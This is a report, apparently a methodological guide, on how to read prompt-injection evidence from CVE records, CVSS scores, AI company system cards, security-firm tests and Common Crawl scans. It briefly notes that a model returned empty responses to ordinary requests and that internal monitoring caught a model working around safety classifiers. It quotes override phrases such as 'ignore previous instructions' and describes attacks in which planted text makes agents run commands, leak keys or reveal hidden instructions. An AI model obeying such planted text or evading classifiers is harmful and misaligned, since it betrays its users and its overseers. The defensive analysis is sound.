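| CVE-2026-136267, Kiro Web | Content that the agent repeats to the user can run commands | Unclear | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| CVE-2026-126767, OpsTree REMS | A logged-in user can make the assistant reveal its hidden instructions | Yes, direct | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| CVE-2026-124158, IBM i | A logged-in user can gain administrator rights through a library call | No | 8.8 | Not given |
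| CVE-2026-123653, DeepSeek-Reasonix | Unsafe prompt input; a linked exploit runs commands through an instruction file | Yes, indirect | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| CVE-2026-123498, Vikunja veans | Project titles and tasks can give orders to a coding agent | Yes, indirect | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| CVE-2026-115415, Strands Agents Tools | A crafted prompt can expose passwords and keys | Probably | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| CVE-2026-114107, Vibe-Trading | Web pages and documents can make the agent run commands | Yes, indirect | 8.8 | 8.7 |
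| CVE-2026-109440, LangAlpha | Web content can make the agent run code | Yes, indirect | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| CVE-2026-106020, Johnson Controls installer | Search order hijacking | No | Not given | 8.6 |
| CVE-2026-102344, Lavish | A website can read local files and queue text for an agent | Partly | 8.1 | Not given |

Five of the ten are clearly prompt injection and a sixth probably is. In Lavish, the main fault is a local server that doesn't check who is connecting to it, which lets an intruder inject text, among other things. The flaw in Kiro Web, Amazon's coding agent, is borderline because the model may only have repeated hostile text that other software then ran, without following any instructions in it.

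The IBM and Johnson Controls records appear unrelated to language models. IBM i is an operating system for business servers, and the flaw is that a program calls a library without specifying its exact location, so a user can substitute their own code. Search order hijacking is a related attack, in which someone puts a malicious file where a program will look first. The standard label for this kind of flaw is CWE-427, so someone at each company probably picked 1427 by accident. The Johnson Controls description begins with the name of the prompt injection label, so a keyword search wouldn't catch the error. Anyone averaging the severity of "prompt injection vulnerabilities" from this list would include an 8.8 for an ordinary flaw in IBM i.

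The label also misses some prompt injections. CVE-2025-53773 is filed under CWE-77, the broader category that contains CWE-1427, but including everything under CWE-77 would bring in ordinary command injections. Common Weakness Enumeration also recommends considering another label if the main concern is that a product built its prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". CNAs apply this guidance inconsistently. VulnCheck, a security firm that issues CVE numbers, put indirect injections in Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha under CWE-1427 alone, while the vulnerability database VulDB gave a vulnerability in DeepSeek-Reasonix a second label for mixing untrusted data with trusted data.

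VulnCheck issued four of the ten records, and all four describe real prompt injections. If VulnCheck chose a different label next year, the count would fall sharply without any change in the products. A count by label therefore partly measures how a few organisations label vulnerabilities.

CISA had not recorded active exploitation for any of the ten. It noted a public proof of concept for four and entered "none" for the other six. But it made its entry for Kiro Web only 80 minutes after the record appeared, so that entry reflects only what CISA knew then.

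### What a CVSS score measures

Version 3.1 of CVSS, which is still common, calculates a base score from the answers to eight questions. Four concern how hard the attack is: how the attacker reaches the target, how complex the attack is, what access the attacker needs beforehand and whether a user has to do something. The fifth is whether the damage extends to other components. The last three concern harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system. Each answer has a fixed numerical value. For the Copilot flaw, the harm part of the formula comes to 5.87 and the difficulty part to 1.83. Their sum is just over 7.7, which CVSS rounds up to 7.8.

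Amazon gave the same answers for the Kiro Web flaw as Microsoft gave for the Copilot flaw, except that Amazon entered "network" where Microsoft entered "local". That one answer raises the difficulty part from 1.83 to 2.84 and the overall score from 7.8 to 8.8. The difference is defensible, since Kiro Web runs on Amazon's servers and Copilot's agent ran on the developer's own machine. But in both cases an outsider's text could cause commands to run in the victim's working environment, and a reader who saw only the scores might think the Kiro Web attack was worse.

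The flaws in Kiro Web, Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha all score 8.8 under CVSS version 3.1, but under version 4.0 Kiro Web's scores 7.5 and the other two score 8.7. Version 4.0 adds a question about whether certain conditions must hold before an attack can work, and Amazon answered yes for Kiro Web. Amazon doesn't explain its answer, but according to the description, the attack needed an agent running one of certain models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 or GLM-5. Version 4.0 also distinguishes attacks that need a user to do something specific from those that need only normal use of the product, and Amazon chose the former. The other two flaws had no special conditions and needed only normal use. A CVSS score without its version number is therefore ambiguous, and an average that mixes versions is meaningless. Review articles also sometimes misreport scores, so it is safer to take them from the vulnerability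 record.

Neither version of CVSS measures how often an attack works, so an attack that works once in a hundred attempts can get the same metric values as one that always works. The security firm Tenable reports in its advisory *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* that hiding instructions in a file's name did not succeed on every attempt. The finder of CVE-2025-53773 also built a variant of the attack with invisible text, which worked several times but was unreliable, and models often refused it.

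The scores also poorly reflect the harm that can follow the first step of an attack. The flaw in Strands Agents Tools, Amazon's toolkit for building agents, could expose the keys to a customer's cloud accounts. Amazon scored it 5.9 under version 4.0 and entered no harm to other systems, although it advised customers to replace any keys that the agent could have seen. The damage a thief could do with those keys depends on the accounts they open, which differ between customers.

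VulnCheck gave the lowest score in the range, 2.1, to a flaw in Vikunja veans, which connects a coding agent to a project planner. Text in a project title could make the agent run commands. VulnCheck gave Vibe-Trading 8.7, although its agent also ran commands it had read in someone else's text. The gap is partly justified, because an attacker needed to be a member of the Vikunja project, while anyone could plant text on a web page for Vibe-Trading, which ran commands with full administrator rights. Scores like these reflect the product around the model much more than the injection.

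### Reading the records one by one

The alternative to labels is for people to read each record and decide what happened. Two research teams did this in 2026.

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain", and found 295. They excluded 35 whose software had nothing to do with language models and drew a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260. Two of the researchers independently assigned each sampled advisory to one or more of the OWASP risk categories. They put 44% under supply chain risks, 20% under excessive agency (giving the model too much freedom to act) and 18% under prompt injection.

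The two researchers' agreement was 0.76 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good, but it covers all the categories together, so agreement on prompt injection alone may have been higher or lower. Because the sample is small, chance alone could move the 18% by about six percentage points in either direction, which would mean between 31 and 62 prompt injections among the 260 advisories. The OWASP category also includes jailbreaking.

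Shifat and colleagues also found that GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a language model is involved, so they had to read about each of the 133 software packages to find out. CWE-1427 wasn't among the ten most common labels in their set. The most common was CWE-94, a label for code injection that predates language models.

The other study, *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026), used a stricter test. It counted a vulnerability only if exploiting it required a language model to do something, such as write the harmful code or choose the harmful tool. The researchers started with 230 open-source components listed by a bug bounty platform for AI software and had 2,888 vulnerabilities after removing duplicates. Five security researchers labelled each one separately and then settled their disagreements. Only 41, or 1.4%,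 met the definition. Another 75 affected software built on language models but didn't need the model to act, and the rest were unrelated.

The 18% and the 1.4% are compatible because Shifat and colleagues started from advisories that mentioned language models, while Ma, Rong and colleagues started from every known flaw in a set of components, most of them conventional. The 41 cases aren't a count of prompt injections, because some involve software that mishandles a model's output and the researchers left out cases with too little evidence. Still, both studies show that counting every vulnerability in an AI product as an AI vulnerability is misleading.

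Twenty-one of the 41 vulnerabilities (51.2%) were rated critical, the highest severity band. The researchers conclude that vulnerabilities of this kind are more severe than conventional ones, though they give the gap as 30.3 percentage points in the abstract and 35.1 in the body of the paper. Selection may explain part of the difference in severity. In 20 of the 41 cases, the software ran code that the model had written, which is easy to demonstrate and clearly serious. An injection that only skews a summary is less likely to get a record.

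### Flaws that never get a record

Flaws in hosted services, which run on the vendor's own computers, are the easiest to fix without leaving a public record. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, describes an early case in which Microsoft patched flaws that let attackers steal data from Copilot through prompt injection, but didn't disclose the details of the fix. Reprompt is a more recent attack on the consumer version of Copilot. According to HackingPassion, a victim who clicked a link let the attacker's server keep questioning Copilot about them, even after they closed the chat. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Microsoft has confirmed a patch. Once a vendor changes a hosted service, outsiders can no longer test the old version, so they depend on what the vendor and the finder choose to publish.

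The CVE Program's rules leave vendors some discretion over flaws in their own cloud services. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), often the vendor itself, should disclose a flaw and assign it a CVE number if the flaw could cause significant harm or if anyone else needs to act on it. When the vendor has already fixed its own servers, customers may have nothing to do, so the decision depends on whether the CNA thinks the flaw could cause significant harm. A CNA may not refuse a number solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. Some vendors do publish records for these flaws. Microsoft published one for EchoLeak, and Amazon published one for Kiro Web, which states that customers don't need to do anything.

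Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders to report flaws, but they discourage reports of flaws outside their scope. Google launched one for its AI products in October 2025 that excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. An injection still qualifies if it can harm someone, rather than only showing that the model obeyed it. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* lists qualifying attacks, including an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends summaries of a user's email to an attacker.

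Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives three reasons why an earlier version of the programme excluded jailbreaks. They typically affect only the user's own session, it is hard to tell whether two reports describe the same jailbreak, and there may be an infinite number of them. The last two reasons also apply to indirect injection, since anyone can reword a working injection and submit it as new. The first doesn't, because the victim is someone other than the attacker. A bounty rule doesn't determine whether a flaw gets a CVE number, but it gives researchers less reason to report injections with mild effects, so public records probably contain too few of them.

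Vendors and finders also disagree about whether a model's behaviour is a vulnerability, so similar findings may be recorded or dismissed depending on who receives the report. The engineer John Russell reported four problems in Microsoft Copilot. TecnetOne describes one as direct and indirect prompt injection that exposed the assistant's hidden instructions, and another let Russell run commands in Copilot's sandbox, a sealed-off area for running code. Microsoft closed the cases because they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities", according to a quote in HackingPassion. Its position is reasonable if the instructions contained no secrets and the commands couldn't leave the sandbox. But VulnCheck issued a CVE record for OpsTree REMS because a user could make its assistant reveal its hidden instructions, which is much the same as the first Copilot finding.

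GitHub's response to another report is harder to defend. *GitHub Copilot CLI Vulnerabilities Allow Remote Code Execution and Malware Download*, by sarelta, summarises an attack on the command-line version of Copilot. Planted text could make it download and run malware without the user's approval. GitHub confirmed the findings but called them "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk", though it might tighten the feature later. The attack's outcome is very close to that of CVE-2025-53773, which Microsoft rated 7.8 and fixed.

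The CVE rules can support either side of such disputes. They advise CNAs not to count the bypass of a detection method as a vulnerability if the method is well known to be imperfect, and a vendor could apply that to any injection that gets past a filter. But they also define a vulnerability partly as something that allows a violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy", and few users would expect a stranger's text to run programs on their computer. When a CNA can't reach a clear decision, the rules recommend issuing a CVE number.

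### A database under strain and a rising total

The NVD used to offer some protection against vendors' judgements, because its analysts aimed to examine every record and gave each one a severity score of their own. On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that the analysts could no longer keep up with submissions, which had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier.

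The NVD still lists every record, but its analysts now add details only to those that meet certain criteria, such as flaws that attackers are known to exploit. They no longer routinely add a second score when the CNA has supplied one. NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Users can ask for an exception by email.

As a result, the vendor's score will often be the only one for a prompt injection flaw. Searching the NVD by product may also miss records that have no product list. The gaps will probably be largest for small open-source agents, like several of those in the table, because few organisations outside the field depend on them. A chart of NVD severity scores that spans April 2026 combines two scoring practices, so a change around that date may not reflect a change in the flaws.

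Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined more than 300,000 CVE records from the past decade and found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026, with a growing share rated critical or high. NIST saw growth of only about a third in the first quarter, so most of the increase must have come later in the year. The researchers studied the increase because AI agents can now find vulnerabilities in real software without human help. The CVE Program has prepared for more such discoveries with its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which is meant to let AI companies issue records for the flaws they find.

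An analyst should compare any rise in prompt injection records with the growth in all vulnerability records. Suppose there are 20 prompt injection records in 2025 and 45 in 2026, an increase of 125%. If all records grew by 110% over the same period, prompt injection's share of the total rose by only about 7%. Even that increase could reflect more agents on the market or more CNAs using the label. The analyst should also sort records by publication date rather than by the year in the CVE number, which may be the year someone reserved the number.

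More records don't necessarily mean more attacks. Lbath and colleagues found that the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed in 2026, although the number of disclosures had more than doubled.

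## Reading test results published by AI companies and security firms

AI companies test their products for prompt injection and publish some of the results, mostly in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. Security firms test the same products and publish their findings in reports and blog posts. These are often the only attack success rates available for the systems people use now, because research papers come out later than the products and vulnerability records don't measure how often an attack works. But the testers usually have something to sell, and changing the test can change the rate for a single model more than a hundredfold.

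### One model, three rates

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has three published attack success rates as a coding agent. Anthropic reported a rate of 0.41% in June, according to a summary by the agency Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives two more rates for Fable 5, 9.70% and 86.87%.

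The two September figures differ because they come from different versions of Shade, an automated attack tool made by Gray Swan, the company behind the competition that Dziemian and colleagues report. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it against newer models on the same 40, with 200 attempts at each. The version that reached 86.87% had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Anthropic regards it as a stress test, since real attackers rarely practise on the exact situation they will face.

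The jump from 0.41% to 9.70% has a less obvious cause. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are filters that look for risky requests in areas such as hacking. When they flag a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer instead. Anthropic first included this fallback in its tests in September, and Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests sent to Fable 5. The 9.70% therefore reflects almost entirely how Opus 4.8 performed. But Opus 4.8 had a rate of only 2.09% in June, so something else about the test probably changed too.

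Fable 5.1 has the same problem. The stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, all on requests that Opus 4.8 answered. Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of the requests, so it must have followed the planted text in nearly nine out of ten of those. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 and never followed the planted text. This result may make Fable 5.1 look more resistant than it is, because the classifiers decided which requests reached it and probably diverted the attacks that looked most like hacking.

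The right figure depends on the question. Someone studying the model would want the results for Fable 5.1 alone. A company using the product needs the rate with fallback, and perhaps with Anthropic's injection probes as well. These detectors inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and they lowered the rate to 12.80%.

The choice of attacker can reverse a ranking of models. Claude Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older Shade attacker (2.68% compared with 9.26%) but much worse against the stronger one (90.93% compared with 56.87%).

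### Four rates that can't be ranked

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared two days after Anthropic's. It reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests, an attack success rate of 0.21%. Both companies also published results from a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its competitions.

| Condition | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% | Claude Fable 5.1: 1.0% | Claude Fable 5.1: 56.87% |
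|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the figure measures | Share of attempts that succeed | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | Share of attempts that succeed |
| Attacks | Written by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | Fixed list of 1,810 | Fixed list of 1,804 | Written by Shade, after training on the test scenarios |
| Tasks | Indirect injection; mix of tasks not given | Coding, tool use, computer use | Coding, tool use, computer use | Coding |
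| Safeguards | Not stated | On | General classifiers on, injection probes off | General classifiers on, injection probes off |
| Model that answered | Astra | Astra | An older model in 23% of runs | An older model for about 64% of requests |
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Gray Swan | Gray Swan | Gray Swan |

A writer could quote these figures accurately and report that Astra resists injection far better than Fable 5.1 (0.21% against 56.87%) or far worse (8.5% against 1.0%).

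The 0.21% and 56.87% figures are barely comparable. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train Astra as well as to test it, so the model had already been trained against this kind of attacker. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but it describes no such precaution for prompt injection. In Anthropic's test, the attacker had the advantage because Shade had practised on the test itself. Neither figure predicts how often attacks will succeed in real use. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* rightly warned that the 3.77% rate OpenAI published for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was not the probability of a breach in real use.

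The two benchmark results can be compared much more fairly. The same tester ran both with the same number of attempts, and the lists of attacks were nearly the same length. The difference in safeguards should have helped Astra, because OpenAI submitted a version with safeguards on and Anthropic left its injection-specific ones off. Fable 5.1 therefore probably resisted these attacks better than Astra did.

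The size of the gap means less, because Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on many models, and Anthropic notes that models targeted in the competitions tend to do worse, since participants tailored attacks to them. Anthropic reports results only for models that weren't targets, while OpenAI doesn't state whether Astra was one. Rates also differ widely between tasks. Fable 5.1's rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools, so the 4.1% is more relevant than the overall figure to a company planning to let it control a desktop.

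Even results from the same benchmark should be dated, because the benchmark can change. In July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's September figure for the same model and number of attempts is 4.8%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results in between, which probably explains most of the increase. Comparing Opus 5's July rate with Fable 5.1's September rate of 1.0% would suggest that Fable 5.1's rate was half as high, but in the September results it was almost four fifths lower.

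### What only the company can see

A company collects data from its product in use, and outsiders see almost none of it. The company can see which emails and web pages its detectors flag, how often they flag something, and what the agent does next. It can also search old logs when somebody reports a new attack.

AI companies publish very little data on prompt injection in live use. Anthropic runs injection probes across many of its products, so it should know how often they flag something. But the prompt-injection results in its September card all come from tests, as do those in OpenAI's, and neither company says how many attacks it blocked in live use. Companies can publish rates from live monitoring, as Anthropic does in the same card for a different problem. Its monitoring of Fable 5.1's sister version inside the company found certain kinds of misbehaviour, such as working around safety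 classifiers, in fewer than 0.01% of completions.

Google has described its testing process in detail without giving an attack success rate. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains how Google gathers new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, paid outside researchers and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check it for duplicates and add it to a catalogue. They then generate variants and run them against products such as Gmail and Docs, with and without a given defence. Customers would want to see the results of this comparison. Gavish writes that attacks now succeed less often, but the only percentage in the post is a 75% increase in the production of synthetic test data. A competitor has published a rate for a recent Google model. Anthropic's card gives Gemini 3.7 Flash an attack success rate of 9.2% within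 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark.

Companies have some good reasons to publish little about the attacks they block. A detailed account of what a filter catches would help attackers get around it, and the flagged text may contain customers' private data. The number of blocked attacks would also be hard to interpret on its own, because it would include false alarms and leave out attacks the detector missed. Suppose a detector checks ten million documents a day and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, which could easily outnumber the real attacks.

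Still, some of the companies' arguments depend on this unpublished data. Anthropic considers its 200-attempt tests harsher than reality, partly because an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to be noticed. Anthropic could check its own traffic to see whether that happens. But it also points out in the card that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes, which allows a thousand attempts while each victim receives only one email. An attacker can also open an account and practise on the product in private.

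### Studies by security firms

Security firms and trade publications often summarise their findings in one striking number. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (June 2026) states in its headline that only 11% of agents "survive a single hostile document". This sounds as if someone sent a hostile document to 100 agents and 89 obeyed it.

The study behind the article, the AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), scored 100 commercial and publicly available agents on how many ways an attacker can reach the agent, how much damage a hijacked agent could do, and how strong its defences are. The 11% are the agents AIRQ classed as "Fortified Leaders", which have both many routes of attack and strong defences. An agent with few routes of attack would fall outside that group however safe it was, so being in the other 89% doesn't mean an agent failed.

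The scores may still be useful to a buyer. A coding agent with broad permissions and weak defences is a bad risk even if nobody has attacked it yet, and Tech Times reports that coding and computer-use agents scored worst. But the 11% is not an attack success rate and doesn't belong in a table of them. Two other figures in the article, an 89% rise in "AI-enabled attacks" and a break-in at more than 600 firewalls, don't belong there either, because they concern attackers' use of AI in general. Tech Times advises treating those as vendors' findings, not audited totals.

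The security firm Reco tested models directly. It published the results on a page where readers are invited to request a product demonstration. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had almost the same safety score, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 usually explained what looked suspicious and declined. In the tests of resistance to prompt injection, Fable 5 returned nothing 52% of the time.

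An empty response stops the attack, but it also leaves the user without the summary or code they asked for. A success test that looks only for harmful actions will still count it as a perfect result. The empty response may have come from Anthropic's classifiers rather than the model, in which case a customer whose requests fall back to another model would see different behaviour. Reco deserves credit for looking beyond its own score, which it could have published alone.

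*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method from a 14-model study on eSecurity Planet, a trade site that also carries sponsored content. Salbego calls the method adaptive and "isolated-variable", meaning that the tester changes one thing at a time. It is hard to do both, because isolating the effect of the model would mean sending every model the same attacks, whereas an adaptive attacker revises its attacks for each one. The comparison can still be fair if the attacker has the same starting point and budget against every model, so those are the details to check. Precision depends on how many scenarios and attempts each model faced, not on the number of models.

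### Commercial interest and access

Companies choose which results to promote. In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. In July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet", in a post quoted by Willison (2026). In September, Fable 5.1 was reported to be the most robust model on the benchmark, and OpenAI described Astra as its most robust model. These claims may all be true of the tests behind them, but the September card also showed that the stronger Shade hijacked Opus 5 in 90.93% of coding attempts.

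The Decoder went further than Cherny and suggested that Opus 5 may have solved injection in the browser, because no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with success in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios. In September, Anthropic tested Opus 5 in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attacks succeeded in seven scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode, which combines the probes with a second filter on the agent's actions. Anthropic had developed these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and reused them without revising them to get past auto mode. The test therefore shows only how auto mode performs against a fixed list of attacks. Anthropic warns about such lists in the same card, citing Nasr and colleagues.

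Anthropic nevertheless provided the best evidence against the optimistic reading of Opus 5. It published the 90.93% figure and disclosed that some earlier tests labelled as having the model's step-by-step reasoning off had run with it on. Outsiders would have struggled to produce the most informative results, because they can't switch off the probes that always run in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's office product, and would have had trouble working out which attacks succeeded through the fallback model.

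Unfavourable results deserve somewhat more trust than favourable ones, since a company has little reason to exaggerate them. But the stronger Shade test's results were partly favourable to Anthropic, because Fable 5.1, then its newest model, had the lowest rate of those tested when the probes were on.

Outside testers can have a commercial interest in the results too. Gray Swan sells AI security testing, and it built its benchmark with the companies whose models it tests. Such a firm benefits when its attacks find weaknesses, but it also needs the developers' cooperation, so its incentives partly offset each other. The arrangement also lets readers compare competing models on a similar test, which they can rarely do. Dismissing every result with a commercial interest behind it would leave almost no evidence about current products.

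### The minimum a published result should state

A company's result should answer the same questions as a research paper's, including what counted as success, how many tries each goal got and who ran the test. Tests of products also need to state:

- **System:** the date, the product, and any other model that may answer in place of the one named.
- **Safeguards:** which ones were on, ideally with a separate result for each setting.
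- **Attacker:** which models and scenarios the attacker practised on, and whether the developer trained the model against it.
- **Counts:** the scenarios, attempts and successes, as whole numbers.
- **Usefulness:** how much ordinary work the system still completed, with empty responses counted as failures.
- **Interests:** who paid for the test, and what the payer and the tester sell.
- **Changes:** anything that differs from the last result published under the same name.

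The date matters because these figures quickly become outdated. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, ten weeks after the Fable 5.1 card. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a new system card that has its own section on prompt injection.

The counts behind percentages matter because test sets are often small. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a computer through the screen, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages fit 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's September test of this kind. If this test also used 14, attackers succeeded in three fewer scenarios with safeguards on.

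One of Anthropic's computer-use results nearly meets the standard. In September 2026, with step-by-step reasoning on and injection probes off, Claude Fable 5.1 obeyed planted instructions in 2 of 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios. The attacker was Shade, which Gray Swan had optimised on those scenarios, and one of the two successes came through Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't report what counted as success in each scenario or how many of its ordinary tasks the agent finished.

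## Reading scans of the web and other counts of attempts

Company tests show how a product responds to attacks that testers wrote. To learn whether anyone else is attacking, researchers look for attempts, which are injection texts that other people have planted. Most researchers search the public web because anyone can download a copy of much of it, while mailboxes and company files are private.

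### How a scan works

Scans of the web usually use Common Crawl, a free archive that takes a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They gathered typical attack phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", from research papers and security blogs. They swapped in other verbs and nouns to produce variants, then searched every page for the resulting 3,963 phrases.

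The researchers found 27,860 matches. Most were false alarms, because tutorials, news stories and security articles quote the phrases attackers use. They sorted the matches into groups with similar wording and placement, read samples, and opened unclear pages in a browser. They kept a match only if the text worked as an instruction to an AI system rather than as a quotation or explanation. That left 12,075 injections, or 43% of the matches.

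The 43% combines matches in HTTP headers, all of which the researchers accepted as real, with matches found elsewhere, only about 30% of which were real. Headers are technical information that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display, and the researchers reasoned that such a phrase has no ordinary use there. Headers supplied 5,408 of the 12,075 injections.

People have to do much of this checking because injections are so rare. Even an automatic filter that wrongly flagged one harmless page in 10,000 would raise 120,000 false alarms across 1.2 billion pages, about twelve for every page on which Khodayari and colleagues found a real injection.

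### From matches to a rate

The 12,075 injections were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. That is about 8 per million of the 1.2 billion pages and about 11 per million of the 24.8 million hosts.

The study's headline number is larger, 15,387 injections out of 31,206 matches, and appears in the abstract next to the 1.2 billion pages. But 3,312 of those injections came from Censys and Shodan, which are search engines for machines connected to the internet. The researchers asked these services only for pages that contained the phrases, so they have no count of the pages that didn't. These 3,312 cases help show what injections look like, but they can't be used to calculate a rate.

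Dividing 15,387 by 1.2 billion gives 12.8 injections per million pages, when the correct figure is 10.1. The same mistake inflates the rate for hosts much more. Dividing the 2,042 affected hosts from all three sources by 24.8 million gives 82 per million, about seven times the correct rate.

Whether a scan counts pages or hosts also matters. A site operator can add a header to every page by changing one setting, and the affected hosts in Common Crawl had an average of 34 affected pages each. One request to tell users to visit a particular site occurred 1,262 times, all on a single host. Counting hosts is better in such cases, but on a job board, hundreds of employers may each write their own advertisement, so counting pages comes closer to counting the people involved.

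Neither rate measures how likely an AI agent is to come across an injection. An agent that opened 1,000 randomly chosen pages from the archive every day would come across about three affected pages a year. But real agents don't choose pages at random, and Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites. An attacker can also push a hostile page up the search results, which makes agents more likely to open it without changing the number of hostile pages.

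### What the text asks for and who wrote it

Khodayari and colleagues sorted all 15,387 injections by purpose. The shares add up to more than 100% because one injection can have several purposes.

| Purpose | Injections | Share | Hosts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 | Print the word "cabbage" five million times |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 | Do not use this page for training |
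| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 20% | 245 | Begin the job application with "I AM A BOT" |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | 121 | Drop the current task for an unrelated one |
| Promoting a person, product or site | 1,521 | 10% | 139 | Give only a positive review |
| Stealing data | 13 | 0.1% | 10 | Email any available API keys to this address |

The researchers class disruption as offensive and content protection as defensive, but the two overlap. The most common text, which occurs 3,504 times, is an instruction to the AI system to return random numbers. One version adds that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their own intellectual property. Its author was probably trying to protect the site by spoiling a scraper's data.

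An analyst who counts all disruption as attacks will report thousands of them, while one who counts only attempts to steal data or run destructive commands will find at most 170, or 1.1% of the total. Several of those look like jokes, including a request for a copy of the model's prompt data "and a limerick about cheese".

Site operators placed 80.6% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% were in material that platforms host for others, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and other posts by users. The familiar scenario of a stranger planting text on a trusted site therefore accounts for a small share of the injections. Site operators can still be hostile, as when a fraudster builds a fake shop.

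Many of the injections were also old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year before, 66% already contained an injection. A second scan would count much of the same text again, so adding the totals of two scans would overstate the number of attempts.

The definition of an injection can change a count even more than the choice of pages or hosts. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the security firm Signals Corps examined the headers of 217 million Common Crawl responses. It found 7,959 sites that sent headers aimed at AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts. Both numbers are accurate, but the first could be misreported as a count of attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found 5,408 header injections in about five and a half times as many pages, a far bigger difference than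 the larger sample would explain. A stricter definition may explain part of the gap, and counting each site once would explain more of it. Signals Corps also read the llms.txt files, which site owners write for language models, of 113,457 sites and found injection attempts in two.

### Whether AI systems obey

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections work by asking 13 models to summarise 100 web pages, each containing a different injection. Each model received every page in four formats, from plain text to the server's full response, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials (1.6%).

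The study's figure of "up to 8%" is the rate for the three smallest models when they read plain text, about 24 successes in 300 trials. The two closed commercial models, one of which was GPT-5.4, followed the injected instructions in 5 of 800 trials across all formats. Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because converting a page to plain text removes the markup that shows which passages the author had hidden.

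The low rates on the other formats are partly misleading, because a model that fails to produce a summary hasn't resisted the attack. Some models couldn't process such long inputs, and about a quarter of the trials with full server responses ended in an error. In six trials, a model warned about the injection but followed it anyway.

The 1.6% success rate applies to these trials, not to injections on the web as a whole. The researchers removed duplicates before drawing their sample, so a wording that occurs thousands of times counted no more than one that occurs once. The models also had no tools and only one task, so a model that obeyed would usually have spoiled a summary. The trials couldn't test whether an agent would have gone on to take a harmful action.

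In *Prompt Injection Experiment*, Monperrus (2026) tried to measure how often AI agents obey injected prompts on a live website. For 11 days in April 2026, Monperrus's own pages carried invisible text asking AI agents to open a certain address and include their own name and a code for the prompt they had read. Outsiders made 48 requests to the address, 11 of which included the code. None of those 11 also included a real name.

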